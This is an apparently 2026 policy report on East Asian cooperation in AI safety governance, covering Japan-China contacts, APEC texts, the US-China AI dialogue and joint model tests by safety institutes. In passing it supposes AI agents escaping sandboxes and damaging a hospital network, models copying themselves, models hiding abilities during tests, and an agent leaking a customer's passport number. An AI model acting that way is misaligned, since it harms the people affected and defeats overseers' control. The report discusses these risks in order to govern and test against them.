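*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that misunderstandings do more to damage trust between East Asia and the West, relative to fundamental disagreements such as those over values, than people usually suppose. Its examples include Western accounts of China's social credit system, which often describe a patchwork of local and commercial schemes as a single score for every citizen. One co-author, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, later warned the UN Security Council about extinction.

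The paper also argues that real differences in values needn't prevent cooperation. Governments can sometimes agree on a practical measure for different reasons, without agreeing about every use of AI. For example, China and Japan could use the same test for whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, even though China's government censors chatbots and Japan's doesn't. To reduce misunderstanding, the paper recommends translating important documents, exchanging researchers and developing joint research agendas.

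Later events support the argument about values, since China's safety framework and the Hiroshima code overlap on several risks, including models that copy themselves. It is less clear that misunderstanding is the main obstacle. In the Pew survey by Poushter and colleagues, only 7% of Japanese adults and 21% of South Koreans trusted China to regulate AI effectively. Some of that distrust may come from poor information, but Japan and China also have a territorial dispute and opposing military interests, which people in both countries can understand well. The paper also came out before the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in 2022, which created a dispute over access to chips that better translation won't settle.

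### Why Japan has few safety researchers

Shoka Kadoi opened the LessWrong discussion about alignment in Japan in March 2023. Yamakawa later listed eight reasons there why the country was passive on extreme risk. He is well placed to judge, as a former chief editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit.

Four of his reasons are cultural. Besides agile governance, he lists an optimistic view of AI as a partner, which he attributes to polytheism and anime; a preference for discussing concrete situations over abstract ones; and *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what a superior wants and not disagreeing. He gives two psychological reasons, that people don't realise AGI is feasible and that the scale of an existential risk makes it hard to believe in. The last two reasons are international. Most discussion is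 in English, and the rest of the world expects little from Japan because the country has little presence in either the technology or risk strategy.

One participant in the discussion showed low expectations by asking whether promoting alignment in Japan was important at all, since progress towards powerful AI seemed to be coming from the United States. If funders think the same way, they will send their money elsewhere, and Japan will continue to have little presence.

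Language is a weaker explanation. Members of AI Safety Tokyo argue in *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers* that a lack of translation isn't holding the field back, because any Japanese reader with a browser can already use machine translation. One of them thinks nobody has properly explained why British and American views on AI matter in Japan. Chinese researchers also face a language barrier, yet several of China's best-known computer scientists have warned about extreme risk.

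General ignorance of AI isn't the problem either. In the Pew survey, 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in any of the 25 countries, compared with 21% in South Korea. But Yamakawa's point is about AGI in particular, and he may be right. Koskinen writes in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* that existential risks from AI are almost unheard of among Japanese politicians and the public.

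#### People and money

The Japanese AI safety community is small but growing. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) reported only a "minor presence" of Japanese researchers in alignment. It put the number of active members in ALIGN's online workspace at about 100 in mid-2024, but some were volunteers, so there were fewer full-time researchers. Koskinen's 2026 overview lists about 80 events in a year and five organisations besides the government's safety institute: AI Safety Tokyo, ALIGN, Shiba AI Lab, AGI Hub and TARA Tokyo.

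Koskinen estimates that these groups could hire about 35 researchers and ten other staff in 2027 if they had another US$2.1 million. He is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and is asking for the money, so his estimate may be too high. The failures he reports are more persuasive. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only very small ones for event venues succeeded. Researchers who move to Japan often leave the field after about six months because they can't find funding.

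Government money is much less scarce. The Japan AI Safety Institute received ¥8.8 billion (about US$56 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, up from ¥380 million a year earlier. But Koskinen says the institute gives no grants and had not published an evaluation of a frontier model. It seems to be preparing to do more. A research engineer writes in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* that a Tokyo start-up is building an environment for evaluating frontier models under contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office.

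The engineer thinks Japan's main problem is that it has no plan for what its researchers should specialise in. Singapore has concentrated on checking AI systems that companies want to deploy. Every six months, South Korea's safety institute evaluates the performance and safety of every model in a national competition. This gives its staff regular practice on Korean models, and Japan could do the same with the foundation models it is now funding. The engineer also teaches a technical safety course to more than 20 students in Tokyo, and the course has since spread to Taipei and Hong Kong.

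These figures cover only Japan, so they can't rank the four research communities by size. They also don't show that more researchers would produce stricter laws. China's prominent scientists, for example, have not secured a binding duty to test for loss of control. Japan's government launched the Hiroshima Process and its safety institute when the country's independent research community was still tiny.

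Expert communities probably matter more for the ideas in a rule than for whether a government adopts one. In Britain and the United States, where many of the measures originated, companies and non-profit groups employed people to work out the details. A Japanese official who wanted to propose something new in 2023 had few people at home to ask. More money for Japan's safety institute will help with this only if some of it pays for original research, not just guides and joint tests.

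## Have Japan and China worked together on long-horizon AI issues?

Japan and China have talked about advanced AI, but there is little sign that they have worked on it together. In May 2024 their governments endorsed a sentence on the importance of "mutual communication on AI". That December, a Japanese executive told a forum of Japanese and Chinese experts in Tokyo that AI might escape human control. A dispute over Taiwan has cut off most high-level contact since November 2025.

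### What would count as working together

The clearest evidence of cooperation would be a government channel on advanced AI that officials could use to warn each other about an escaped AI agent. Joint tests, joint research on loss of control, a bilateral safety commitment, or regular expert meetings that repeatedly discussed the subject would also count. The Bletchley Declaration is weaker evidence because Japan and China signed it along with 26 other countries and didn't have to negotiate directly with each other.

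Some cooperation could easily go unnoticed, because officials talk in private and some of the many papers that Japanese and Chinese computer scientists publish together may concern safety. A few such papers would be evidence only that individuals cooperate. A funded programme or shared tests would be needed to show cooperation between the two countries.

### Two paragraphs in a summit declaration

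The leaders of China, Japan and South Korea have held three-way summits since 2008, and the three countries set up a permanent secretariat in 2011. Their ninth summit took place in Seoul on 27 May 2024. The *Joint Declaration of the Ninth ROK-Japan-China Trilateral Summit* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions AI in two of its 38 paragraphs.

In one, the three governments promise to "strive to resume" the lapsed meetings of their science ministers and of their information technology ministers. In the other, they note the need to deal promptly with AI's possible effects on daily life and the importance of communicating with each other about AI. They also acknowledge South Korea's work in hosting the AI Seoul Summit, which had ended five days earlier.

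The declaration does not mention loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or the testing of models, and it names no agency and sets no date for work on AI. The three governments were much more specific about health. They adopted a separate joint statement on preventing and preparing for pandemics, and they committed their disease-control agencies to closer work through an existing forum and symposium. Their patent offices also got a ten-year plan.

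The governments could have used the ministers' meetings to discuss advanced AI, but they had promised only to try to revive the meetings. Even at a revived meeting, the ministers might have spent their time on research grants and mobile networks.

The three foreign ministers met in Tokyo in March 2025. According to TRT World, they were expected to discuss North Korea and trade, and Japan's minister said afterwards that they would promote "future-orientated cooperation". Japan and China also held their first high-level economic dialogue in six years, and the agenda included China's ban on Japanese seafood. The TRT World report doesn't mention AI, although a short news report could easily leave out a line from the official record.

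### The dispute over Taiwan

In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law would allow it to use force in support of an ally. She had met Xi Jinping in South Korea a week earlier. According to Anews' *Chinese, Japanese leaders shake hands at APEC summit amid soured ties* (2026), China responded by discouraging travel to Japan and restricting imports of Japanese seafood and exports of rare earths. Takaichi has refused to retract the remark.

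The dispute quickly spread to meetings unrelated to Taiwan. Beijing asked to postpone a meeting of the Japanese, Chinese and South Korean culture ministers, according to Adnkronos' *Japan-China-S. Korea Ministerial Meeting Postponed*. The three governments also indefinitely put off their tenth summit, which Japan was due to host in December 2025, according to a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei relayed in Mail.ru's *Nikkei*. A South Korean presidential election and the resignation of Takaichi's predecessor had already made the summit hard to schedule, but the Taiwan remark seems to have ended any prospect of an early meeting.

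Relations had hardly improved a year later. In September 2026, the Korea Times commentary *The region has no table, Korea must rekindle the trilateral* (2026) described them as the worst since the two countries normalised ties in 1972. Takaichi then made her first visit to China as prime minister, to attend the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. She and Xi shook hands twice but held no formal talks. The second handshake lasted about ten seconds, according to Jawa Pos' *Hubungan Jepang-Tiongkok Tetap Dingin, Sanae Takaichi Tinggalkan APEC Tanpa Dialog* (2026), an Indonesian report based on Kyodo News.

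Takaichi told reporters she had thanked Xi for the invitation and congratulated China on hosting the events. Reports of the encounters don't mention AI, and ten seconds would have been too short to discuss it. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi shakes hands with Takaichi as ties remain strained* reports that a Japanese foreign ministry spokesman called the first handshake "normal protocol". The Standard's *Japan's Takaichi says wants 'constructive and stable relationship' with China* (2026) quotes her as wanting to pursue dialogue.

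Xi greeted Prime Minister Shinzo Abe with an equally stony face at a summit in Beijing in 2014, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Thông điệp của Thủ tướng Nhật Bản Sanae Takaichi*. But the two held formal talks at that summit, and relations slowly recovered. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of similar talks between Xi and Takaichi, or of a new date for the three-way summit.

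### The Tokyo-Beijing Forum

Experts came closer to addressing long-horizon AI issues together than governments did. Since 2005, the Genron NPO, a Japanese think tank, and the China International Communications Group, a state publishing body, have organised the annual Tokyo-Beijing Forum (the Beijing-Tokyo Forum in Chinese accounts). The Genron NPO's *Japan and China Hold Genuine Discussion on Building Peace* (2023) describes it as the only "Track 1.5" forum between the two countries, meaning one that brings together officials and private experts. Both governments backed the 2024 meeting, according to China's State Council.

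The forum's October 2023 meeting in Beijing included a panel on AI. Toshio Iwamoto, an adviser to the Japanese technology company NTT DATA, worried about misinformation, unemployment and people replacing human relationships with AI ones. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University made the most practical proposal. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI Governance Should Conform to Human Values*, he suggests that the participants set up a working mechanism, agree on basic AI principles for the two countries and send a proposal to policymakers.

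The organisers adopted part of this idea in their closing text, The Genron NPO's *19th Tokyo-Beijing Forum* (2023). They agreed that a digital society needs common principles and promised to keep working towards them, but they did not mention a working mechanism. The only dangers of generative AI they named were leaks of personal data and false information. The experts' call for common principles also came at an unlucky time, because the two governments were committing themselves to separate ones. Xi had announced China's own AI governance initiative two days earlier, and the G7 published Japan's Hiroshima principles ten days later.

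Iwamoto went further at the next forum, held in Tokyo in December 2024. According to *Promoting AI Governance Jointly* (Li and Tang, 2024), he said that AI governance should also prevent possible long-term risks, "such as AI going out of human control". At the same session, Wang Zhongyuan, president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, called for the two countries to work together on "AI security research" and exchange talent. Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, he could have meant research on models that resist human control, on protection against hackers, or both.

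Other participants had different priorities. Gao Shaolin, an adviser at a Peking University research centre on AI and law, proposed exchanges on legislation and joint research on technical standards, according to Zhong and Li (2024), in *Beijing-Tokyo Forum Discusses Building a Digital Future for All*. Fumihiko Kamio of Japan's Nomura Research Institute thought countries should avoid rules that hold back productivity. Yuan Yue, who chairs a Chinese research company, said China preferred to give businesses a friendly environment while responding to risks.

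Both accounts of the session come from Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper whose editor-in-chief promoted China's initiatives there. Its claim that the participants "spoke highly" of a Chinese plan for data flows therefore deserves some caution. The remark about human control is more credible because it came from a named Japanese speaker and did not promote Chinese policy.

Web searches in English, Japanese and Chinese found no joint text from the 2024 forum. One may well exist, since the organisers had issued one the year before, and it would show whether they took up Iwamoto's point. The organisers did sign an agreement to continue the forum from 2025 to 2034. Iwamoto, Kamio and Gao had all attended the AI sessions two years in a row, so the forum was beginning to look like a regular expert meeting. Japan's foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, told the opening ceremony that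 news about Japan-China relations was becoming "more and more positive", according to The Genron NPO.

The first meeting under the new agreement was due to open in Beijing on 22 November 2025. Five days before, the Genron NPO announced that its Chinese partner had asked in writing to postpone it because of Takaichi's remark (The Japan Times, 2025). The forum had met every year for two decades, even when relations were bad.

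In 2023 the organisers wrote that when the two countries run into an obstacle, a private dialogue should stay a step ahead of their governments. That is difficult when one organiser is a state body. Government backing gives a Track 1.5 forum access to ministers, but it also lets an angry government stop the meeting just when it would be most useful.

### China's contacts with Western scientists

Chinese scientists have discussed extreme AI risks with Western colleagues much more often, and in more detail, than with Japanese ones. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Four computer scientists convened the first one: Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua University.

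At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai. The statements from these meetings are not binding, but they are far more specific about loss of control than anything known to have come out of the Tokyo-Beijing Forum.

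None of the four conveners was Japanese, and the meetings mainly connected China and the West. A Japanese researcher may have signed one of the statements, but that would suggest personal interest more than contact between the two countries. The one indirect link is Wang's academy, which helped host the Beijing meeting. When he proposed joint research in Tokyo nine months later, the academy already had experience of expert talks about AI escaping control.

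China has other contacts of this kind with Americans. In October 2025, former officials and experts from both countries discussed AI, chips and closer communication between their governments. They agreed on recommendations, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published. Two leaders of China's safety association, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined Senator Bernie Sanders for a public panel on existential risk in April 2026, as MIRI notes.

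The difference extends to heads of government. MIRI also lists a November 2024 meeting at which Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Xi met Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, the same month. In a video message to the Tokyo forum, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two had agreed to respect the documents on which relations rest and to build a constructive and stable relationship. He did not mention an agreement on AI.

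### Why so little came of it

There were good reasons to expect more cooperation. Japan and China are close neighbours, so a pathogen made with AI could spread from one to the other within days. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, so a dangerous flaw in one can affect Japan even if its developer has no office there. The two governments had also already accepted the principle of preparing together for pandemics.

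The dispute over Taiwan explains why contacts stopped in November 2025, but not why they were already rare. The two governments had spent most of the preceding eighteen months repairing their relationship, yet they produced only general language about AI. Bad relations don't necessarily prevent dialogue either, since Chinese and Western scientists began their dialogues a year after the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022.

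More likely, neither country saw the other as its main partner on this subject. Japan has no frontier developer and few safety researchers. A Chinese scientist who wanted to discuss loss of control would probably think first of Berkeley or Montreal, where more people work on it. Japan's officials had put their effort into the G7 and the network of safety institutes, and China belonged to neither. China's safety association appeared publicly only in February 2025, which left it and Japan's institute about nine months to build ties before relations between the two countries broke down.

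Japan's alliance with the United States may have made Japanese officials more cautious about working with China. American and British partners in the Japanese safety institute's joint exercises could hesitate to share sensitive test methods if they thought the methods might reach Beijing. The worry is plausible, but no public evidence shows that it stopped a particular project.

The lack of a frontier developer can't be the whole explanation, because Singapore doesn't have one either. On 2 December 2024, the day before the Tokyo forum opened, more than 60 experts, officials and company representatives attended a conference on AI governance at the National University of Singapore. Tsinghua was one of the hosts, according to Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024 Opens* (2024). Singapore also belongs to the safety institutes' network. Unlike Japan, it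 has the advantage of having no territorial dispute with China, but its example suggests that a country can work with American allies and still host Chinese experts.

### Would it matter without Washington?

Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company escapes from a test and gets into an Osaka hospital's network. Japanese officials would need to know which model it was, whether other copies were running and how to cancel its access. The company might be able to answer within minutes. Without an agreed contact, though, Japan would have to go through diplomats who have barely spoken for a year, or ask the United States to use its new AI dialogue with China. Meanwhile, the agent could keep damaging the hospital's systems.

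A direct line between the two governments would be useful even if they agreed on nothing else. They would have to name an office on each side, decide what counts as a serious incident and promise to share technical details quickly. Japan and China could also compare test results, for example on whether a Chinese model still refuses the same requests when they are made in Japanese.

The sceptical case is that Japan has no control over the companies that matter most. If Tokyo and Beijing agreed to ban training any model able to copy itself, the ban would restrict Chinese developers but leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google free to continue. Beijing would have no reason to accept this, and Japan couldn't offer American restraint in return. Japan could offer chipmaking materials and equipment, which China wants, but that would undermine its main ally's export controls.

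Xue Lan's complaint that AI already has too many fragmented agreements also applies here. A Japan-China declaration on human control would probably repeat what both countries have already signed elsewhere, and it would not help the hospital in Osaka.

The sceptics are right that a deal to limit the building of advanced AI would achieve very little without the United States. But China can warn Japan about an incident involving a Chinese AI agent without waiting for an American company to act. A Japan-China channel would be harder to defend as a backup in case talks between Washington and Beijing collapse, because contact between Tokyo and Beijing has so far been the first to break down.

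South Korea may be in the best position to restart three-way cooperation with Japan and China. The Korea Times commentary proposes doing this through the existing secretariat. The commentary focuses on the economy, not AI safety, but the same secretariat could arrange the technology ministers' meeting that the three governments said in 2024 they would try to resume. China gave President Lee Jae Myung a much larger welcome in Shenzhen than it gave Takaichi, so it might accept an invitation from Seoul more readily than one from Tokyo.

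Beijing could still refuse, since it would not let even the culture ministers meet. But it has not excluded Japan from every discussion of AI. In July 2026 China hosted a meeting of digital and AI ministers from APEC, which includes Japan, and the meeting adopted a joint statement, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). Officials from the three countries could agree on a list of emergency contacts for AI incidents without Xi and Takaichi having to meet.

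## Has wider coordination in the region produced common safety rules?

As of early December 2026, no forum in the Asia-Pacific was known to have produced a common rule that binds developers of advanced AI. Governments have discussed AI safety often, and their safety institutes have developed some shared methods for testing models. These methods are closer to a rule than most of the discussions are, because a government can later write a test into its law.

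### What APEC adopted in Shenzhen

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is one of the few bodies that include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China and the United States. Its 21 members take part as "economies" rather than states, which allows Taiwan to join under the name Chinese Taipei. Officials negotiate a text through the year, and the leaders adopt it at an annual summit. Any member can block a phrase, and the adopted text is not binding.

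APEC can still produce more than declarations. In 2011 it set up a system for certifying companies that send personal data across borders. Participation is voluntary for both governments and companies, but a certified company that breaks the privacy rules can face action from its own country's regulator. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, but China did not. APEC could conceivably create a similar certificate for AI testing, but its leaders haven't proposed one.

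APEC's first major AI text, the AI Initiative for 2026–2030, came in 2025, when South Korea was the host. According to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), the initiative presents AI as a way to raise productivity. Its priorities include secure and reliable AI, worker training, and infrastructure investment.

China hosted APEC in 2026 and wanted a new statement. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that the proposed text covered the digital economy, AI and human well-being, and addressed the risks of unsafe AI development. It also encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy. EconoTimes adds that it called for "safe and trusted" development. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat chairing the senior officials' talks, announced an "important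 consensus" on AI on 17 November.

Taiwan's delegation gave a different account, telling reporters that China had hoped to settle the leaders' text by that same evening and had failed, according to World Journal's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐* (2026). Members were still arguing over concepts and vocabulary, including the terms "AI" and "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The delegation warned against treating the argument as a simple contest between the United States and China.

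The leaders met on 18 and 19 November and adopted two documents. The main one is the *Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*, which APEC (2026) published in English. In its section on innovation, the leaders use "AI" only in the name of the 2025 initiative and otherwise write "digital and emerging technologies". They encourage members to deal with data leaks, online fraud and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". They also support "responsible approaches" to these technologies, but don't ask for safe development.

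The Chinese version is more direct. In Xinhua's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the sentence on misuse refers to "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The vaguer English wording was probably chosen to avoid the argument over names, since governments that say "AI" and those that say "SI" can both accept "emerging technologies". But readers of the English text can't tell whether the leaders had AI models in mind.

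Even the Chinese wording covers only misuse by people. It covers a criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam messages, but not an AI agent that breaks out of a test without being told to. TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* reports that members intend to fight AI crime together, but in the passage itself the leaders only encouraged each economy to address the risk.

The second document seems to be what remained of China's proposal. APEC (2026) published it as a statement on using digital and emerging technologies for "employment and prosperity". It keeps the uses in health care, education and energy, along with training and better digital access. It omits the risks of unsafe development, and the only safety the leaders mention is "occupational safety and health". They assigned the follow-up work to a group on human resources, whose officials have no obvious reason to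 discuss loss of control.

The public record doesn't show who removed what, so it doesn't establish that Washington was responsible for the change. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) describes AI regulation as an important point of contention between the United States and China, and observers had expected China to push for it during its year as host. But China had its own reasons to accept a weak text, since ending the summit without one would have embarrassed the host. China's own statement was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, so the region lost a general call for safety rather than a test or a threshold.

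APEC's digital and AI ministers met in Chengdu in July and backed secure AI development and responsible adoption, according to EconoTimes. China's industry minister, who chaired the meeting, emphasised computing infrastructure and tools for small businesses, Xinhua reported.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a separate channel, which Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in Beijing in May 2026. It deals with severe risks more directly than APEC does. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" meant mainly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. Five days later, China's foreign ministry referred to an "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

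Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The US government announced it as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". But China's name for the dialogue omitted the term, which was still in dispute at APEC two months later.

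Officials could still warn each other about an escaped agent despite the difference in names, but they would have to agree on which systems the channel covers. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, and none of the agents that caused incidents in 2026 would meet that definition. Officials who read the name literally could argue that the channel doesn't cover any existing model.

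By October the United States and China were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of their next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

It is uncertain what the meeting between Xi and Trump added on AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes this as a pledge by both sides, but notes that the United States hadn't yet published its own account. Xinhua's English report presents it only as Xi's view.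 The same report does distinguish joint decisions from one leader's statements, since it records that the two men agreed to write an action plan for relations.

The next day Bessent claimed more, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If a drone chose its own target during a battle, the first version would require a person to take part in that choice, while the second would require only that a general had ordered the attack.

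Either version would go beyond what Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. Even if both governments confirm one, it would restrict armed forces without changing developers' duties.

Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A published description of the incident channel, including which offices run it and which events they must report, would be a useful sign of progress.

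#### What is left for Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have no seat in these talks, although both have a large stake in them. They host American bases, so a rule about autonomous weapons would affect any war near their territory. Their companies and hospitals also use American and Chinese models.

The two allies could ask Washington to pass on warnings it receives from Beijing. A warning about an escaped AI agent would be as useful to them as to the United States. The United States might hesitate to share information that China had given in confidence, so the allies would do better to ask while officials are still designing the channel than after an incident, when it would be too late.

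They could also do some of the technical work. Officials need a definition of a "serious" incident before they can report one to each other, and staff at safety institutes in Tokyo and Seoul already help write definitions for joint tests. It is unclear whether Washington and Beijing would adopt a definition from a third country. South Korea may have a better chance of being heard than Japan, because it co-chairs preparations for the 2027 UN dialogue and has better relations with China.

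### Agreements between neighbours

In January 2026 Japan's digital minister and his ASEAN counterparts issued a statement on AI, agreeing to cooperate on developing models and preparing related laws. The cooperation on laws could matter for safety, because some ASEAN governments haven't yet decided how strictly to regulate AI. But Japan can offer only its experience of voluntary guidance, and ASEAN's own AI guides are also voluntary.

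Japan and South Korea made a more general promise in August 2025, when their leaders agreed after a summit to work more closely on future industries such as hydrogen and AI. Their joint document was the first in 17 years. South Korea and China signed memorandums on areas including science and digital technology when President Lee visited Beijing in January 2026. Such memorandums record what governments intend to do, and usually include no penalty if they don't do it.

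None of the three agreements is known to commit a government to test a model or to warn its partner about an incident. They cover AI mainly as an industry. South Korea does, however, have working ties on technology with both Japan and China, which lack such ties with each other.

### A research agenda from Singapore

Singapore has had more success bringing rivals together by inviting scientists. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to decide which problems in AI safety research most needed work. They included staff from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and experts from the Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities was published that May.

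The participants sorted the research into three stages. The first is assessing risk, which includes measuring whether a model has dangerous abilities. The second is building systems that behave as their designers intend. The third is control after release, such as monitoring a model and being able to stop it. Each stage backs up the one before it. If a test misses a model's ability to attack networks, careful training may still make the model refuse to use it, and if that fails, a monitor may catch the attack.

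The scientists also looked for research that competitors could share without giving away an advantage. Rival aircraft makers, for example, all gain from knowing why a plane crashed. Similarly, a better method for telling whether an AI model is hiding its abilities during a test would be useful in both Beijing and San Francisco, and it would not in itself make anyone's model more powerful.

Some safety research is harder to share. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, and a detailed test for weapons knowledge can reveal dangerous information. The Consensus does not commit anyone to fund the research it lists. A ministry in Tokyo can use it to decide what to fund, and it shows that American and Chinese experts can agree on the subject in some detail, but those experts did not speak for their governments.

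### Tests that institutes run together

The network of AI safety institutes has also tested models jointly. In its first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when summarising a document. Small differences in how each team ran a test affected the results. A government that reads in a foreign report that a model passed a test therefore needs to know how the testers set it up.

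Japan and South Korea took part in the next exercise, which Singapore led and the network reported in 2025. The teams tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Cantonese and Mandarin. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people reviewed them.

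The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. For example, a model might politely refuse in Korean and then give the harmful instructions anyway. A judge that put too much weight on the refusal would mark that answer as safe. The teams concluded that testers need translations that suit the local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers, and stricter checks on the AI judge.

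These results are more useful for learning about testing than for ranking languages by safety. If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 120 in each category. If a model answered safely 90% of the time, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 120), or about 2.7 percentage points, and two languages would need to differ by roughly eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A small difference between Japanese and Korean in one category would therefore be very weak evidence that the model is safer in one of them.

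A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The teams again focused more on testing methods than on ranking the models. Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because the final answer can look harmless even if an earlier step was harmful. For example, an agent asked to book a hotel might make the booking correctly but also send the customer's passport number to a stranger. Testers therefore have to read the whole record of what the agent did.

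The joint tests are the nearest thing the region has to a common safety standard, but their coverage has gaps. Neither China nor Taiwan took part as a member, although the teams tested in Mandarin. Most of the categories concern ordinary crime and privacy, not weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, though the cyber tests come closer to severe harm. A bad result also does not by itself oblige a developer to change its model.

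### Which standards could fit together

In a United Nations University study, Chin and colleagues compared rules in Britain, South Korea, China and Singapore to assess how far they could work together. They looked at self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. None of these is frontier AI, but self-driving vehicles and data flows show fairly well what kind of rule can work across borders.

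Countries agree on technical terms more easily than on legal approval. Engineers widely describe driving automation in six levels, from none to full, and China's national standard uses almost the same scale. But while Britain and South Korea belong to a UN agreement under which members can recognise one another's approvals of vehicle equipment, China does not.

Data rules are the hardest to reconcile. China requires an official security review before a company sends "important data" abroad, because it treats some data as a matter of national security. South Korea and Singapore take part in the privacy certification system that began in APEC. A company can adapt its paperwork from one system to the other, but that won't help if Chinese officials refuse to let the data leave.

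Testers in all four countries could agree on how to measure whether an agent breaks out of a sandbox, much as engineers agree on levels of driving automation, but not on a single list of forbidden answers, since China's list includes political speech. Data rules could also hinder incident reports. If an agent caused damage from a data centre in Shanghai, the logs that foreign investigators needed might count as "important data" under Chinese law.

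### Chip 4 and the case for modest aims

An earlier attempt to organise the region ran into difficulty because the group looked like an alliance against China. In 2022 the United States proposed regular talks on semiconductor supply with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, a group the press called "Chip 4" or the "Chip 4 alliance". South Korea hesitated because China and Hong Kong together bought about 60% of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix had large factories in China. China publicly warned South Korea against joining, and Taiwan's presence made the group even more sensitive.

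South Korea joined the talks but avoided calling them an alliance. Senior officials from the four first met by video in February 2023 and discussed ways to warn one another of shortages. The meeting is not known to have produced any common rule. Washington had already acted alone in October 2022 when it imposed its main controls on chip exports to China, and it later negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands separately. Japan and South Korea have since signed two American-led declarations on supply chains, Pax Silica in December 2025 and the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, but Taiwan signed neither.

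A proposal from August 2026 draws on Chip 4 to argue for light coordination, in which officials exchange test methods and incident forms. South Korea wouldn't have to choose a side, and Taiwanese experts could contribute without a treaty. But light coordination may produce only more meetings. Chip 4 was little more than a series of talks by 2023, and it still caused South Korea diplomatic trouble.

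The table sorts the channels by what they had produced as of early December 2026.

| Channel | East Asian participants | Talk, shared methods or duties? |
|---|---|---|
| APEC's AI texts | All four | Talk |
| US–China AI dialogue | China | Talk, with an incident channel agreed but not publicly described in detail |
| US–China understanding on military AI | China | Possibly a political duty on governments, if China confirms it; none on developers |
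| Japan–ASEAN statement | Japan | Talk |
| Japan–South Korea and South Korea–China agreements | Japan, South Korea, China | Talk |
| Singapore Consensus | Experts from Japan, South Korea and China | Shared research priorities |
| Joint tests by safety institutes | Japan, South Korea | Shared methods |
| Chip 4 | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Talk, about chips only |

Shared methods become binding only when a national government requires them. South Korea has the best opportunity to do this, because its ministry is still working on a notice that would make developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents. It could design the reporting form with Japan's safety institute, so that developers would give both governments the same facts. Officials in both countries could then compare reports, even if reporting became compulsory in South Korea and stayed voluntary in Japan.
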